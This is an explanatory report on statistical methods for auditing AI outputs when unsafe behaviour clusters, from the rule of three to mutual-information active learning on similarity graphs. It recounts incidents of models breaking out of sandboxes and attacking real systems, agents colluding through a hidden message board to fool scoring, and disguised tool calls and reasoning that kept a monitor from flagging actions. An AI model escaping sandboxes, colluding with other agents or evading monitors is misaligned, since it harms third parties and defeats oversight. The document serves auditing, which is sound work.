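# Choosing Which AI Outputs to Review When Unsafe Behaviour Is Correlated Across Similar Outputs

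## Auditing a large set of outputs when unsafe ones come in groups

In an audit of an AI system's behaviour, people check outputs from a corpus, a fixed, finite set of outputs that the system has produced. Each output is a response, a conversation or the transcript of an agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself). A reviewer reads an output and labels it unsafe (1) or safe (0). Labelling takes time and money, so reviewers can label only a limited number of outputs, called the review budget. The misbehaviour rate is the share of the corpus that a reviewer would label unsafe. It is unknown before the audit, and the auditor can learn it exactly only if people read every output.

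Auditors can usually review only a tiny fraction of the outputs. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 4,000 years to read them all. Software can do much of the sifting, but its results need checking too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses a language model to judge whether outputs are harmful, warns that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that they miss. Human labels remain the standard, and the auditor has to decide which outputs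 people should label.

Unsafe outputs often come in groups. All four of Anthropic's incidents, for instance, occurred in evaluations that one outside partner built. Outputs that share a prompt, a tool or a set-up can also share a fault. An auditor can represent this as a similarity graph, where each node is an output and edges join outputs that look alike or arose under shared conditions. If the graph is good, a verdict on one output is also evidence about its neighbours. The auditor can then use active learning, which means using the labels collected so far to choose the next output to review.

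### What the auditor may be after

"Audit" covers at least three different jobs. A safety team that wants to fix a model needs as many examples of misbehaviour as its budget allows. Someone cleaning transcripts for reuse as training data needs a verdict on every transcript, including the great majority that no person will read. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator overseeing that decision, may care mostly about the misbehaviour rate and how far off the estimate could be.

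Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, gave each of these jobs its own score. The score for active search is the number of targets found. The score for active surveying is the negative variance of the surveyor's belief about how many targets the whole set contains, so a narrower belief scores higher. Most research on active learning had pursued the remaining job, training a model that predicts labels well. Garnett and colleagues point out that a series of observations can work very well for searching or surveying and still leave a model that is uncertain, or clearly wrong, over large parts of the data. An auditor therefore has to settle the goal before choosing which output to review next.

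### Random review and the rule of three

The simplest plan is simple random sampling, in which the auditor draws n outputs so that every possible set of n is equally likely to be chosen, then labels them. The auditor doesn't need a graph or a theory of why the model produces unsafe outputs. The share of unsafe outputs in the sample estimates the share in the corpus, and if the sample contains none, the auditor can still calculate an upper bound on the rate.

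Suppose the true rate is p. The chance that n random reviews all come back safe is (1 − p)^n, as long as n is small beside the corpus. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, n random reviews would find at least one unsafe output more than 95% of the time. So when n random reviews find none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 such reviews, the bound is about 1%. The 95% is how often the procedure gives a bound that holds, not the probability that this corpus's rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand.

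*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. It also warns that using the bound to assign a frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since the true rate could be zero even when the bound is 1%. The same warning applies to AI audits.

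The rule requires many more prompts as misbehaviour becomes rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many are needed for safety tests of language models. To keep the chance of a clean result below 5% when the true rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 independent prompts. At 0.1% the tester needs 2,995, and at 0.01%, 29,956. These lower rates matter because, as *Estimating Tail Risks* finds, many harmful outputs are rare for a "safe" model but would still occur at the volume of a real deployment.

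Estimating a misbehaviour rate takes even more reviews than ruling one out. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, separates the two calculations, since a vet may want to know how common a disease is or only whether a herd has it. By Stevenson's formula for estimating how common a disease is, a corpus of 100,000 outputs with a 1% misbehaviour rate needs about 8,700 random reviews to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value (between 0.8% and 1.2%) with 95% confidence, compared with the 300 that were enough to detect that some misbehaviour was present.

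### Belief before and after a review

Unlike random sampling, methods that choose reviews adaptively require the auditor to start with a probability and update it using Bayes' theorem. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

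Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a corpus has no unsafe outputs and that 1% of it is unsafe. The auditor reviews 300 outputs at random and finds none unsafe. This result was certain if the corpus had no unsafe outputs, and had a probability of 0.99^300, about 4.9%, if 1% of it was unsafe. The auditor's probability that 1% of the corpus is unsafe should therefore fall from 50% to about 4.7%.

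Likelihood ratios multiply, so it is convenient to add their logarithms. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. The 300 clean reviews provide about 4.35 bits, or 0.0145 bits each. Kaur uses the same unit to show that a clean result can be weak evidence when the alternative rates are closer together. With 520 clean prompts, the evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% is 3.8 bits, a factor of about 14. The same prompts give less than 0.4 bits for 0.05% over 0.1%, a factor of 1.3.

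Bits also measure how unsure the auditor is in the first place. If an output has probability p of being unsafe, the entropy of its label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A label's entropy is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is one bit, and zero when the label is certain. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.081 bits, so a reviewer who opens a random output from a corpus that is 99% safe learns very little on average, because they already expected it to be safe. If the labels of 100,000 outputs are independent, their total entropy is about 8,100 bits, and each review removes only about 0.081 bits.

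### Three hundred reviews, spent in different ways

Now suppose the outputs are related. A corpus holds 100,000 outputs, 100 from each of 1,000 task templates. A template is a task description with some details left to fill in. Again 1% of the corpus is unsafe, but this time every output from 10 templates is unsafe and all the others are safe. The similarity graph connects each output only to the 99 others from its template. The budget is 300 reviews.

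An auditor who draws the 300 outputs at random from the whole corpus has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of missing every unsafe output, as before. The draws land in about 260 different templates. The rule of three depends on the draws being random, so it holds for this corpus however the unsafe outputs are grouped.

Another auditor picks three templates at random and reads all 100 outputs in each. This saves time because a reviewer who has understood a task once can judge its next output quickly, much as Stevenson's vets find it easier to test many animals on one farm than a few on each of many. But the chance that all three templates are clean is 0.99^3, or about 97%. Both auditors find three unsafe outputs on average, although the second finds none about 97% of the time and a hundred or more the rest of the time.

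| How the 300 reviews are spent | Chance of finding nothing | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole corpus | 4.9% | 0.57 percentage points |
| On three whole templates | 97% | 5.7 percentage points |
| One output from each of 300 templates | 2.8% | 0.48 percentage points |

Survey statisticians have a measure for what went wrong. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the variance between groups divided by the total variance, between and within. It is 0 if labels within a group are no more alike than chance would make them and 1 if they are identical. The design effect then compares a sampling plan with simple random sampling: it is the variance of the estimate under the plan, divided by the variance that the same number of random reviews would give. For m reviews in each sampled group, it is approximately

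1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent reviews would be equally informative. Here ρ is 1 and m is 100, so the design effect is 100 and the 300 reviews are only as informative as 3 independent ones. This matches the calculation in bits, where three clean templates give about 0.044 bits of evidence against a 1% rate, a hundredth of what the random reviews gave. Littenberg and MacLean (2006) note in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* that if all the subjects in a group are identical, there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

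Stevenson warns that m is the number of reviews made in each group, which an auditor can choose, and not the size of the group. With one review per template, m is 1 and the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation. In the example, this plan does slightly better than random review because the auditor never reviews two outputs from the same template.

Reading whole templates is inefficient even when unsafe outputs share templates with safe ones. If the 1,000 unsafe outputs make up half of each of 20 templates instead of all of 10, the intraclass correlation falls to about 0.5 and the design effect of reading whole templates falls to about 50. The 300 reviews needed to read three templates then give only as much information as about 6 independent reviews, and they still miss every unsafe output 94% of the time.

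ρ varies greatly by field. Littenberg and MacLean measured 112 characteristics of diabetes patients in 73 medical practices and found a median ρ of 0.0185. Language-model outputs can be much more strongly correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 5,180 maintenance questions generated from 118 engineering rules. Their 95% intervals were 3.2 times as wide when they treated the rule as the unit as when they treated each question as independent. This corresponds to a design effect of about ten, because interval width grows with the square root of variance. Neither language-model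 study measured unsafe behaviour, whose correlation could be higher or lower, so an auditor would have to estimate it from the outputs being audited.

The effective sample size also depends on what the auditor wants to generalise to. For the corpus itself, 300 random reviews count as 300 independent observations. For a claim about how the model would behave on templates nobody has written yet, even labelling all 100,000 outputs would supply only about 1,000 independent observations in the pure-template example. Kaur finds that the distinction matters in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier model, which recorded harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts after testers sampled five responses per prompt. The card supports a rate per prompt but not the rate per response that users would encounter. In one of the four cases, the prompt disrupted the model in only about half of its sampled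 responses.

If the goal is to estimate a rate and the budget is small, reviews should be spread across groups. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this on 67,062 frames from 2,266 television broadcasts, estimating how often the Japanese prime minister was on screen. The intraclass correlation within broadcasts was 0.71. With 5% of frames labelled, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error compared with spreading the labels across all broadcasts. With at least half the frames labelled, it increased the error by at most 7%. Most audits of AI outputs review 5% of the outputs or less. A confidence interval that ignores the groups will also usually be too narrow.

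The same correlation can also help the auditor. Suppose the auditor knows that every template is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and gives each template an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. The uncertainty about the corpus is then about 81 bits instead of 8,100, because there are only 1,000 unknowns. One review settles 100 labels, so 300 reviews, one per template, settle 30,000, and 1,000 settle the whole corpus. For an auditor searching for unsafe outputs, each one found this way identifies 99 more. Garnett and colleagues made a similar point about opinion polls on a social network, where friends tend to agree and it may therefore be better to question someone with many connections before someone who is isolated.

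All of that depends on the auditor being right about the groups. In the version with 20 half-unsafe templates, suppose the auditor still assumed that each template was either all safe or all unsafe, and read one output from each. Half the time, the output read from a bad template would be safe, and the auditor would wrongly clear the 50 unsafe outputs in that template. Real outputs rarely come sorted into templates, and a similarity graph is a guess about which of them will share a label. The question is how an auditor with a limited budget and an imperfect graph should choose each output to review, and whether the resulting labels can be used to estimate the misbehaviour rate among the unread outputs, with accurate error bars.

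## How outputs are linked by similarity, and what real incidents show about grouping

To build a similarity graph, an auditor needs a rule for which outputs to link. The auditor can compare the outputs' text, use records of where they came from, or combine the two. Each rule reflects a different guess about what makes outputs unsafe.

### Joining outputs by their text

To compare texts by computer, the auditor first turns each output into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A common measure of how close two embeddings x and y are is their cosine similarity,

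cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The auditor then links each output to its k nearest neighbours, the k outputs most similar to it. This relation is not always mutual, because an unusual transcript's nearest neighbour may itself be closer to many other outputs. The auditor therefore has to decide whether a match in one direction is enough for an edge. If it is, a corpus of 100,000 outputs with k = 10 has between 500,000 and a million edges, out of about five billion possible pairs. Approximate search software can find most of these edges without comparing every pair.

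Edges can also have weights, so that close neighbours count for more than distant ones. One common formula is

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ is a width that the auditor chooses. With σ = 0.3, a neighbour at distance 0.2 has a weight of 0.80 and one at distance 0.6 has a weight of 0.14. With σ = 1, the weights are 0.98 and 0.84, and the auditor is treating the two neighbours almost alike.

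The best k depends on the size of the groups of unsafe outputs, which the auditor doesn't know. Take the earlier corpus with 100 outputs from each template, and suppose the embeddings separate the templates perfectly. With k = 10, all of an output's nearest neighbours come from its own template. With k = 150, at least 51 come from other templates, because only 99 other outputs share its template. If only four outputs share a fault, even k = 10 is too large, since at least seven of each one's ten nearest neighbours lie outside the group. But a very small k can split a large group into disconnected pieces, and the auditor then learns nothing about the other pieces from a verdict on an output in one of them.

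The auditor must also decide which text to embed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained. Embedding only ChatGPT's reply might place this output among macros that did exactly what their users wanted, while including the user's next message might place it closer to other conversations about lost data.

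### Joining outputs by their origin

Developers usually record which prompt template, environment (the software and simulated world in which an agent works), checkpoint (a saved version of the model), user and agent run each output came from. The auditor can use these records to link outputs without relying on their wording.

Each kind of edge suits a different cause of misbehaviour. If a task encourages cheating, it makes sense to join outputs that share a template. If a set-up is faulty, it makes more sense to join outputs from the same environment, and if training went wrong, outputs from the same checkpoint. Joining conversations by user makes sense when a few people make most of the harmful requests. When reviewers read long agent runs in pieces, joining pieces of the same run makes sense if one bad action makes another more likely.

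Some evidence supports that last link. Anthropic replayed part of a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked systems outside its task, adding a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), training environments that allow cheating, or that are impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training mix for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. Checking an environment can take much less work than reading every transcript it produces, but a wrong verdict affects all of those transcripts.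 Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

An auditor could also link transcripts that contain the same kind of action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts milder incidents into four categories of behaviour, one of which is using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Software can search for the same workaround in transcripts about unrelated tasks, but only after someone has found the first case.

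Origin edges can become very numerous. Joining every pair in a group of m outputs takes m(m − 1)/2 edges, which is 903 for 43 runs but about 50 million for 10,000. A cheaper method is to add one extra node for the group and connect each output to it, which takes only m edges. The auditor can then combine several kinds of link in one weight, for example

w = a × (text similarity) + b × (same template) + c × (same environment),

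where the last two terms are 1 if the outputs share that origin and 0 if not. Setting c higher than a means betting that faulty set-ups explain more of the misbehaviour than similar wording does.

### Measuring whether neighbours share a label

Edge homophily is the share of edges that join two outputs with the same label:

h = (edges joining two safe or two unsafe outputs) / (all edges).

This number is misleading when misbehaviour is rare. If a share p of the outputs is unsafe and the edges join outputs at random, homophily will be about

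h₀ = p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 1% this is 98%, because nearly every edge joins two safe outputs. A more useful measure is (h − h₀)/(1 − h₀), which is 0 for random edges and 1 when neighbours always agree. The table applies both measures to the earlier corpus, in which 1% of outputs are unsafe.

| How the edges join outputs | Edge homophily | Adjusted for chance | Chance that an unsafe output's neighbour is unsafe |
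|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 98% | 0 | 1% |
| Within templates, 20 of them half unsafe | 99% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Within templates, 10 of them wholly unsafe | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The adjusted figures in the two template rows are almost the same as the intraclass correlations from the previous section.

The auditor can't calculate homophily for the whole corpus without labelling it, but can estimate it with a small pilot. The auditor can label a random sample of outputs, then label a few randomly chosen neighbours of each unsafe one. At a 1% misbehaviour rate, a sample of 300 contains three unsafe outputs on average, and reading ten neighbours of each takes 30 more reviews. If 15 of those 30 are unsafe, the estimated rate among neighbours is about 50%, compared with 1% overall, and the graph looks very useful. Checking only the edges within the random sample doesn't work well, because in a corpus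 of 100,000 with k = 10, fewer than ten edges on average would connect two of the 300 outputs.

That estimate still rests on only three starting points. Fifteen unsafe neighbours could mean five around each, or ten around one, five around another and none around the third. The uneven split would mean the graph works for some kinds of misbehaviour and not others. The auditor should keep the neighbours' labels out of any simple average used to estimate the misbehaviour rate, because the neighbours were not a random sample of the corpus. About 5% of the time, a pilot of this size would find no unsafe outputs, leaving the auditor with no starting point to measure from.

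When misbehaviour is very rare, no pilot of practical size will find a case to start from. The auditor might then measure homophily on milder and more common behaviour, such as ignoring a small restriction, and assume that severe cases group in the same way. This extra assumption is reasonable if both kinds of behaviour have the same causes.

### The Anthropic scans

Anthropic faced this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The company began the review on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. In all three, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts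 stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

The three incidents involved six runs. Four were runs of the same evaluation, in which Claude Opus 4.7 could not break into its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with almost the same name. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. The model later concluded that the company was real, and it stopped.

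The review used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration prevented this, and it then broke into a third party's machine.

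Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, which included training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, a total of seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

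A random 1% sample of the 481 million transcripts, about 4.8 million, would include at least one of the seven runs only about 7% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to read about 35% of the corpus, or 167 million transcripts, without repeats (the share f solves (1 − f)⁷ = 5%). Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, with automated tools.

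Narrowing the search by origin raised the rate from one in 69 million to about one in 23,500 (6 of the 141,006 runs in the July review). Someone reviewing those runs at random would need to read about 55,000 for the same 95% chance, which is roughly half a year's work at a transcript a minute. But the narrower search left out the January incident. All these calculations count only the runs that Anthropic found, so the true rate is higher if its software or Claude missed any.

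All seven runs involved the same evaluation partner, a company called Irregular, so linking runs by partner would have connected them. Anthropic did not report finding the fourth incident this way, but Irregular's other runs would have been a good place to look. The January run was a different challenge in Irregular's environment, and the model reached the internet by the same route as the internal research model had.

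Text similarity might have worked less well. Mythos 5's written reasoning usually described the real internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 stated that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. With Mythos 5's reasoning included, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of actions in the transcript. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results. An embedding could similarly place a dangerous transcript among harmless exercises if the transcript includes pages of reasoning about a simulation. An auditor could embed the actions separately and see whether the transcript's neighbours change.

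### The same task, the same model, or both

The Next Web treats the incidents as a failure in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Anthropic's July account similarly described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Anthropic changed this view in its September assessment, finding that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Which explanation an auditor accepts affects how they build the graph, because it determines whether they should look next at other runs in the same environment or other runs of the same model.

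Some evidence comes from Anthropic's replications, in which an automated auditor put eight production models through simulated scenarios based on the incidents. One scenario was a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside its stated scope. Another was a set of tasks that could be completed only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture the flag | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
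|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

All eight models had a rate of 0% in a third scenario, which was based on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how informative each kind of edge would be. If every combination of model and scenario has the same number of runs, the intraclass correlation is about 0.07 for runs grouped by model, 0.16 for runs grouped by scenario, and 0.32 for runs grouped by both. So if one run of Sonnet 4.6 tries to escape its sandbox, that is fairly good evidence about its other runs on such tasks and much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. There were only three scenarios, so adding a fourth could easily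 change these figures. The automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, so neither the rates nor the correlations should be applied to ordinary use.

Runs that share a model and a task can still get different labels. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns a separate capture-the-flag evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the evaluation in 9 of 43 runs. An auditor who read one run at random would find a safe one 79% of the time, and would be wrong to clear the other 42 on that basis. The auditor would need 11 random reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine. At the 82% rate in Anthropic's replication, two reviews would be enough. The number of reviews each group needs therefore depends on how mixed its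 labels are, as well as on how likely it is to contain any misbehaviour.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also built simulated replications of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people outside the task and gave invalid reasons for concluding that they were simulated. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. An auditor who found the behaviour in one model would therefore have good reason to check other models' runs on the same task, but a graph that joins outputs only by checkpoint would not link those runs.

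### Agents that communicated with one another

In the Hugging Face attack, the most useful link between outputs would have been the agents' use of a shared message board, rather than a shared task or similar text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the attack happened. On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal package repository. Some found that they could leave messages in it by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

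ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Linking outputs by task would therefore have helped the auditor find early misbehaviour. But once the agents could communicate, those with many different tasks worked together on ways to fool the scoring system, and the attack grew out of that work. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, METR found that nine of the agents had received assignments that traced back to a single organising agent.

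A graph for this corpus could join two agents whenever one read a message the other wrote. About 58% of the agents on the board, or 700 agents, joined the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, those 700 would be 3.5% of the total, so being on the board would have been a very strong clue that an agent had joined. The comparison is rough because METR looked mainly at agents that had used the board and can't tell from its transcripts how often other agents misbehaved.

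Text embeddings might have missed much of this. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), and a few important messages among pages of ordinary technical work could have little effect on a single embedding of the whole transcript. The agents had also disguised some tool calls to look like different commands. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained such calls, although all the successful cases it found were small tests.

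METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI searched for the name of the message board's location and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. METR then tested this collection by drawing 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because METR drew the messages at random from the board, this check on coverage did not depend on the search that had selected the transcripts. It could not measure communication elsewhere, and METR found that agents had also exchanged files through outside services.

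### Users' reactions as a cue

Everyday conversations may have no shared fault or message board linking them. Sheahan describes how OpenAI instead used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user was becoming more upset. The models also judged whether the assistant had done something to cause this. Conversations with these signs were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

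Reviewing only conversations with double the rate of violations saves a lot of reading, but it misses much of the misbehaviour. If a tenth of conversations show worsening sentiment and violations are twice as common among them as among the rest, those conversations contain only about 18% of all violations. Users may also be happy with a harmful answer, particularly if they asked for it. Some of the problems that OpenAI's models found seemed imperceptible to users, but the search had still started from conversations in which sentiment got worse.

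After finding the problems, the models clustered and summarised them. The results reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. The clusters help identify recurring faults, and an auditor could use them to look for more examples. OpenAI's method, though, did not use them to choose which conversation to review next.

None of these investigations used a similarity graph to choose outputs for review one at a time, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a trial of graph-based active learning on transcripts of misbehaviour. OpenAI's second search for METR came closest. It found hundreds more agents by following a link that the known attackers shared, but people chose the link and collected all the matching transcripts at once.

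## Choosing reviews by mutual information in a stochastic block model

An auditor can also estimate, for every unread output, how much learning its label would reduce uncertainty about all the other labels, then read the output with the highest estimate. Moore, Yan and colleagues (2011) developed this method in *Active Learning for Node Classification in Assortative and Disassortative Networks*, for networks whose edges are known but where each label takes effort to obtain. They tested it on networks of people, words and animals, not on AI outputs. The method assumes only that nodes with the same label connect to the rest of the graph in similar ways, so neighbours don't have to share a label.

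### How edges become evidence

In a stochastic block model, each node belongs to one of k groups, and the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The simplest version for an audit has two groups, safe and unsafe, with separate edge probabilities for pairs of safe outputs, pairs of unsafe outputs and mixed pairs. The graph is assortative if mixed pairs have the lowest probability and disassortative if they have the highest. If edges are directed, such as from the writer of a message to its reader, each direction can have its own probability.

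Let t be a labelling, which gives every output a label. The probability that the model produces the graph G is

P(G | t, p) = ∏ p_ij^(e_ij) × (1 − p_ij)^(N_ij − e_ij).

The product covers every pair of groups i and j. N_ij is the number of possible edges between those groups, e_ij is the number of actual edges, and p_ij is the edge probability.

Missing edges therefore count as evidence too. Suppose two safe outputs have an edge with probability 0.5%, and an unsafe output has an edge to any safe one with probability 2%. An unread output starts with a 1% chance of being unsafe, and it has edges to 4 of the 200 outputs that reviewers have found safe. Each edge multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 4, so the four edges alone would raise the probability to 72%. But each of the 196 missing edges multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.995, and together they cut the odds by a factor of about 20, which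 brings the probability down to about 12%.

### Weighing the possible labellings

The auditor doesn't know the edge probabilities in advance. One option is to plug in the best-fitting values, e_ij/N_ij. Moore and colleagues instead average over all possible values, weighted by a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average has an exact formula:

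P(G | t) = ∏ B(e_ij + α, N_ij − e_ij + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. If α and β are both 1, all edge probabilities are equally plausible beforehand and each factor simplifies to

1 / [(N_ij + 1) × C(N_ij, e_ij)],

where C(N, e) is the number of ways to choose e pairs out of N. This factor is largest when nearly all the possible edges exist or nearly none do. Other values of α and β let the auditor use prior knowledge. For example, *Bayesian nonparametric community detection in assortative stochastic block models* (2025) builds assortativity into the prior, which would make sense if a pilot had already shown that unsafe outputs are usually neighbours.

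Suppose four outputs have only two edges, one between outputs 1 and 2 and one between 3 and 4. A labelling that puts 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other has a likelihood of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/20. One that groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 has a likelihood of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/30 = 1/120. The graph is therefore six times as likely under the first labelling.

Moore and colleagues treat all labellings as equally likely before seeing the graph, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior probability of a labelling, P(t | G), is proportional to P(G | t). Each review rules out every labelling inconsistent with the verdict. In the four-output example, each output starts with a 50% chance of being safe. If a reviewer finds output 1 safe, that chance rises to 71% for output 2 and falls to 31% for outputs 3 and 4.

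### Sampling labellings and scoring reviews

With two labels, 100,000 outputs have 2^100,000 possible labellings, far too many to list, so Moore and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts from a random labelling that agrees with the reviews so far. It picks an unread output at random, calculates the probability of each label for that output given all the other labels, and draws a new label using those probabilities. After enough repetitions, it visits each labelling with a frequency close to that labelling's posterior probability.

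The score for an unread output v is the mutual information between its label and all the other labels:

MI(v) = H(v) − H(v | rest).

H(v) is the entropy of v's label given the graph and the reviews so far. H(v | rest) is the average entropy that would remain if the auditor also knew every other label. MI(v) is the difference between the two. Because mutual information is symmetric, MI(v) is also how much reading v should reduce uncertainty about the other labels. It is high only if v's label is uncertain and strongly related to other labels.

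The sampler provides both terms. Each time it visits v, it calculates v's label probabilities given the current labels of all the other outputs. The entropy of the average of these probabilities estimates H(v), and the average of their entropies estimates H(v | rest). Suppose the probability that v is unsafe is 0.9 on half the visits and 0.1 on the other half. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy on each visit is 0.47 bits, so MI(v) is 0.53 bits. If the probability were 0.5 on every visit, H(v) would still be 1 bit but the mutual information would be zero, because v's probability would not depend on the other labels.

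The auditor reads the output with the highest score, holds its label fixed in the sampler, recalculates all the scores, and repeats until the budget runs out.

### Two scores on a small example

Suppose outputs A and B always share a label and are unsafe with probability 0.1. Output C is unsafe with probability 0.5, independently of the other two. An auditor using uncertainty sampling reads C because its label is the most uncertain, with an entropy of 1 bit compared with 0.47 bits each for A and B. But C's label has zero mutual information with the other labels because it is independent of them. A's label has 0.47 bits because it determines B's, and B's has the same score, so an auditor using mutual information reads A or B.

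With only three outputs, reading A isn't necessarily better than reading C. After reading A, the auditor knows B and has to guess C, making 0.5 mistakes on average. After reading C, the auditor would guess that A and B are both safe, making 0.2 mistakes on average. Reading an ambiguous output removes one hard guess. *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger et al., 2024) identifies this as the flaw in choosing by total uncertainty, since the remaining labels look more certain only because a difficult one has been removed. In a corpus of 100,000 outputs, removing hard guesses one at a time achieves very little.

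Fuchsgruber and colleagues also prove a result that supports choosing nodes by mutual information. They divide the current uncertainty about a node's label by the uncertainty that would remain if every other label were known. Reading the node with the highest ratio gives the largest relative increase in the probability of the true labels for all the other unread nodes. The auditor can't calculate this ratio exactly without knowing the labels, but the average of its logarithm over the labellings the model allows is MI(v).

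Mutual information also has a weakness, because it ignores how many outputs share a label. Output A scores 0.47 bits whether it shares its label with one other output or with 99, because the shared label is the only unknown in both cases. An auditor using this score would choose a pair with a 10% chance of being unsafe (0.47 bits) over a group of 100 with a 5% chance (0.29 bits), even though the group contains five unsafe outputs on average and the pair contains 0.2.

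Moore and colleagues' alternative score, average agreement, does take the number of outputs into account. AA(v) is the average number of outputs, including v, on which two labellings drawn independently from the posterior agree, given that they agree about v. The auditor wants to measure agreement with the true labelling but doesn't know it, so the second draw is used in its place.

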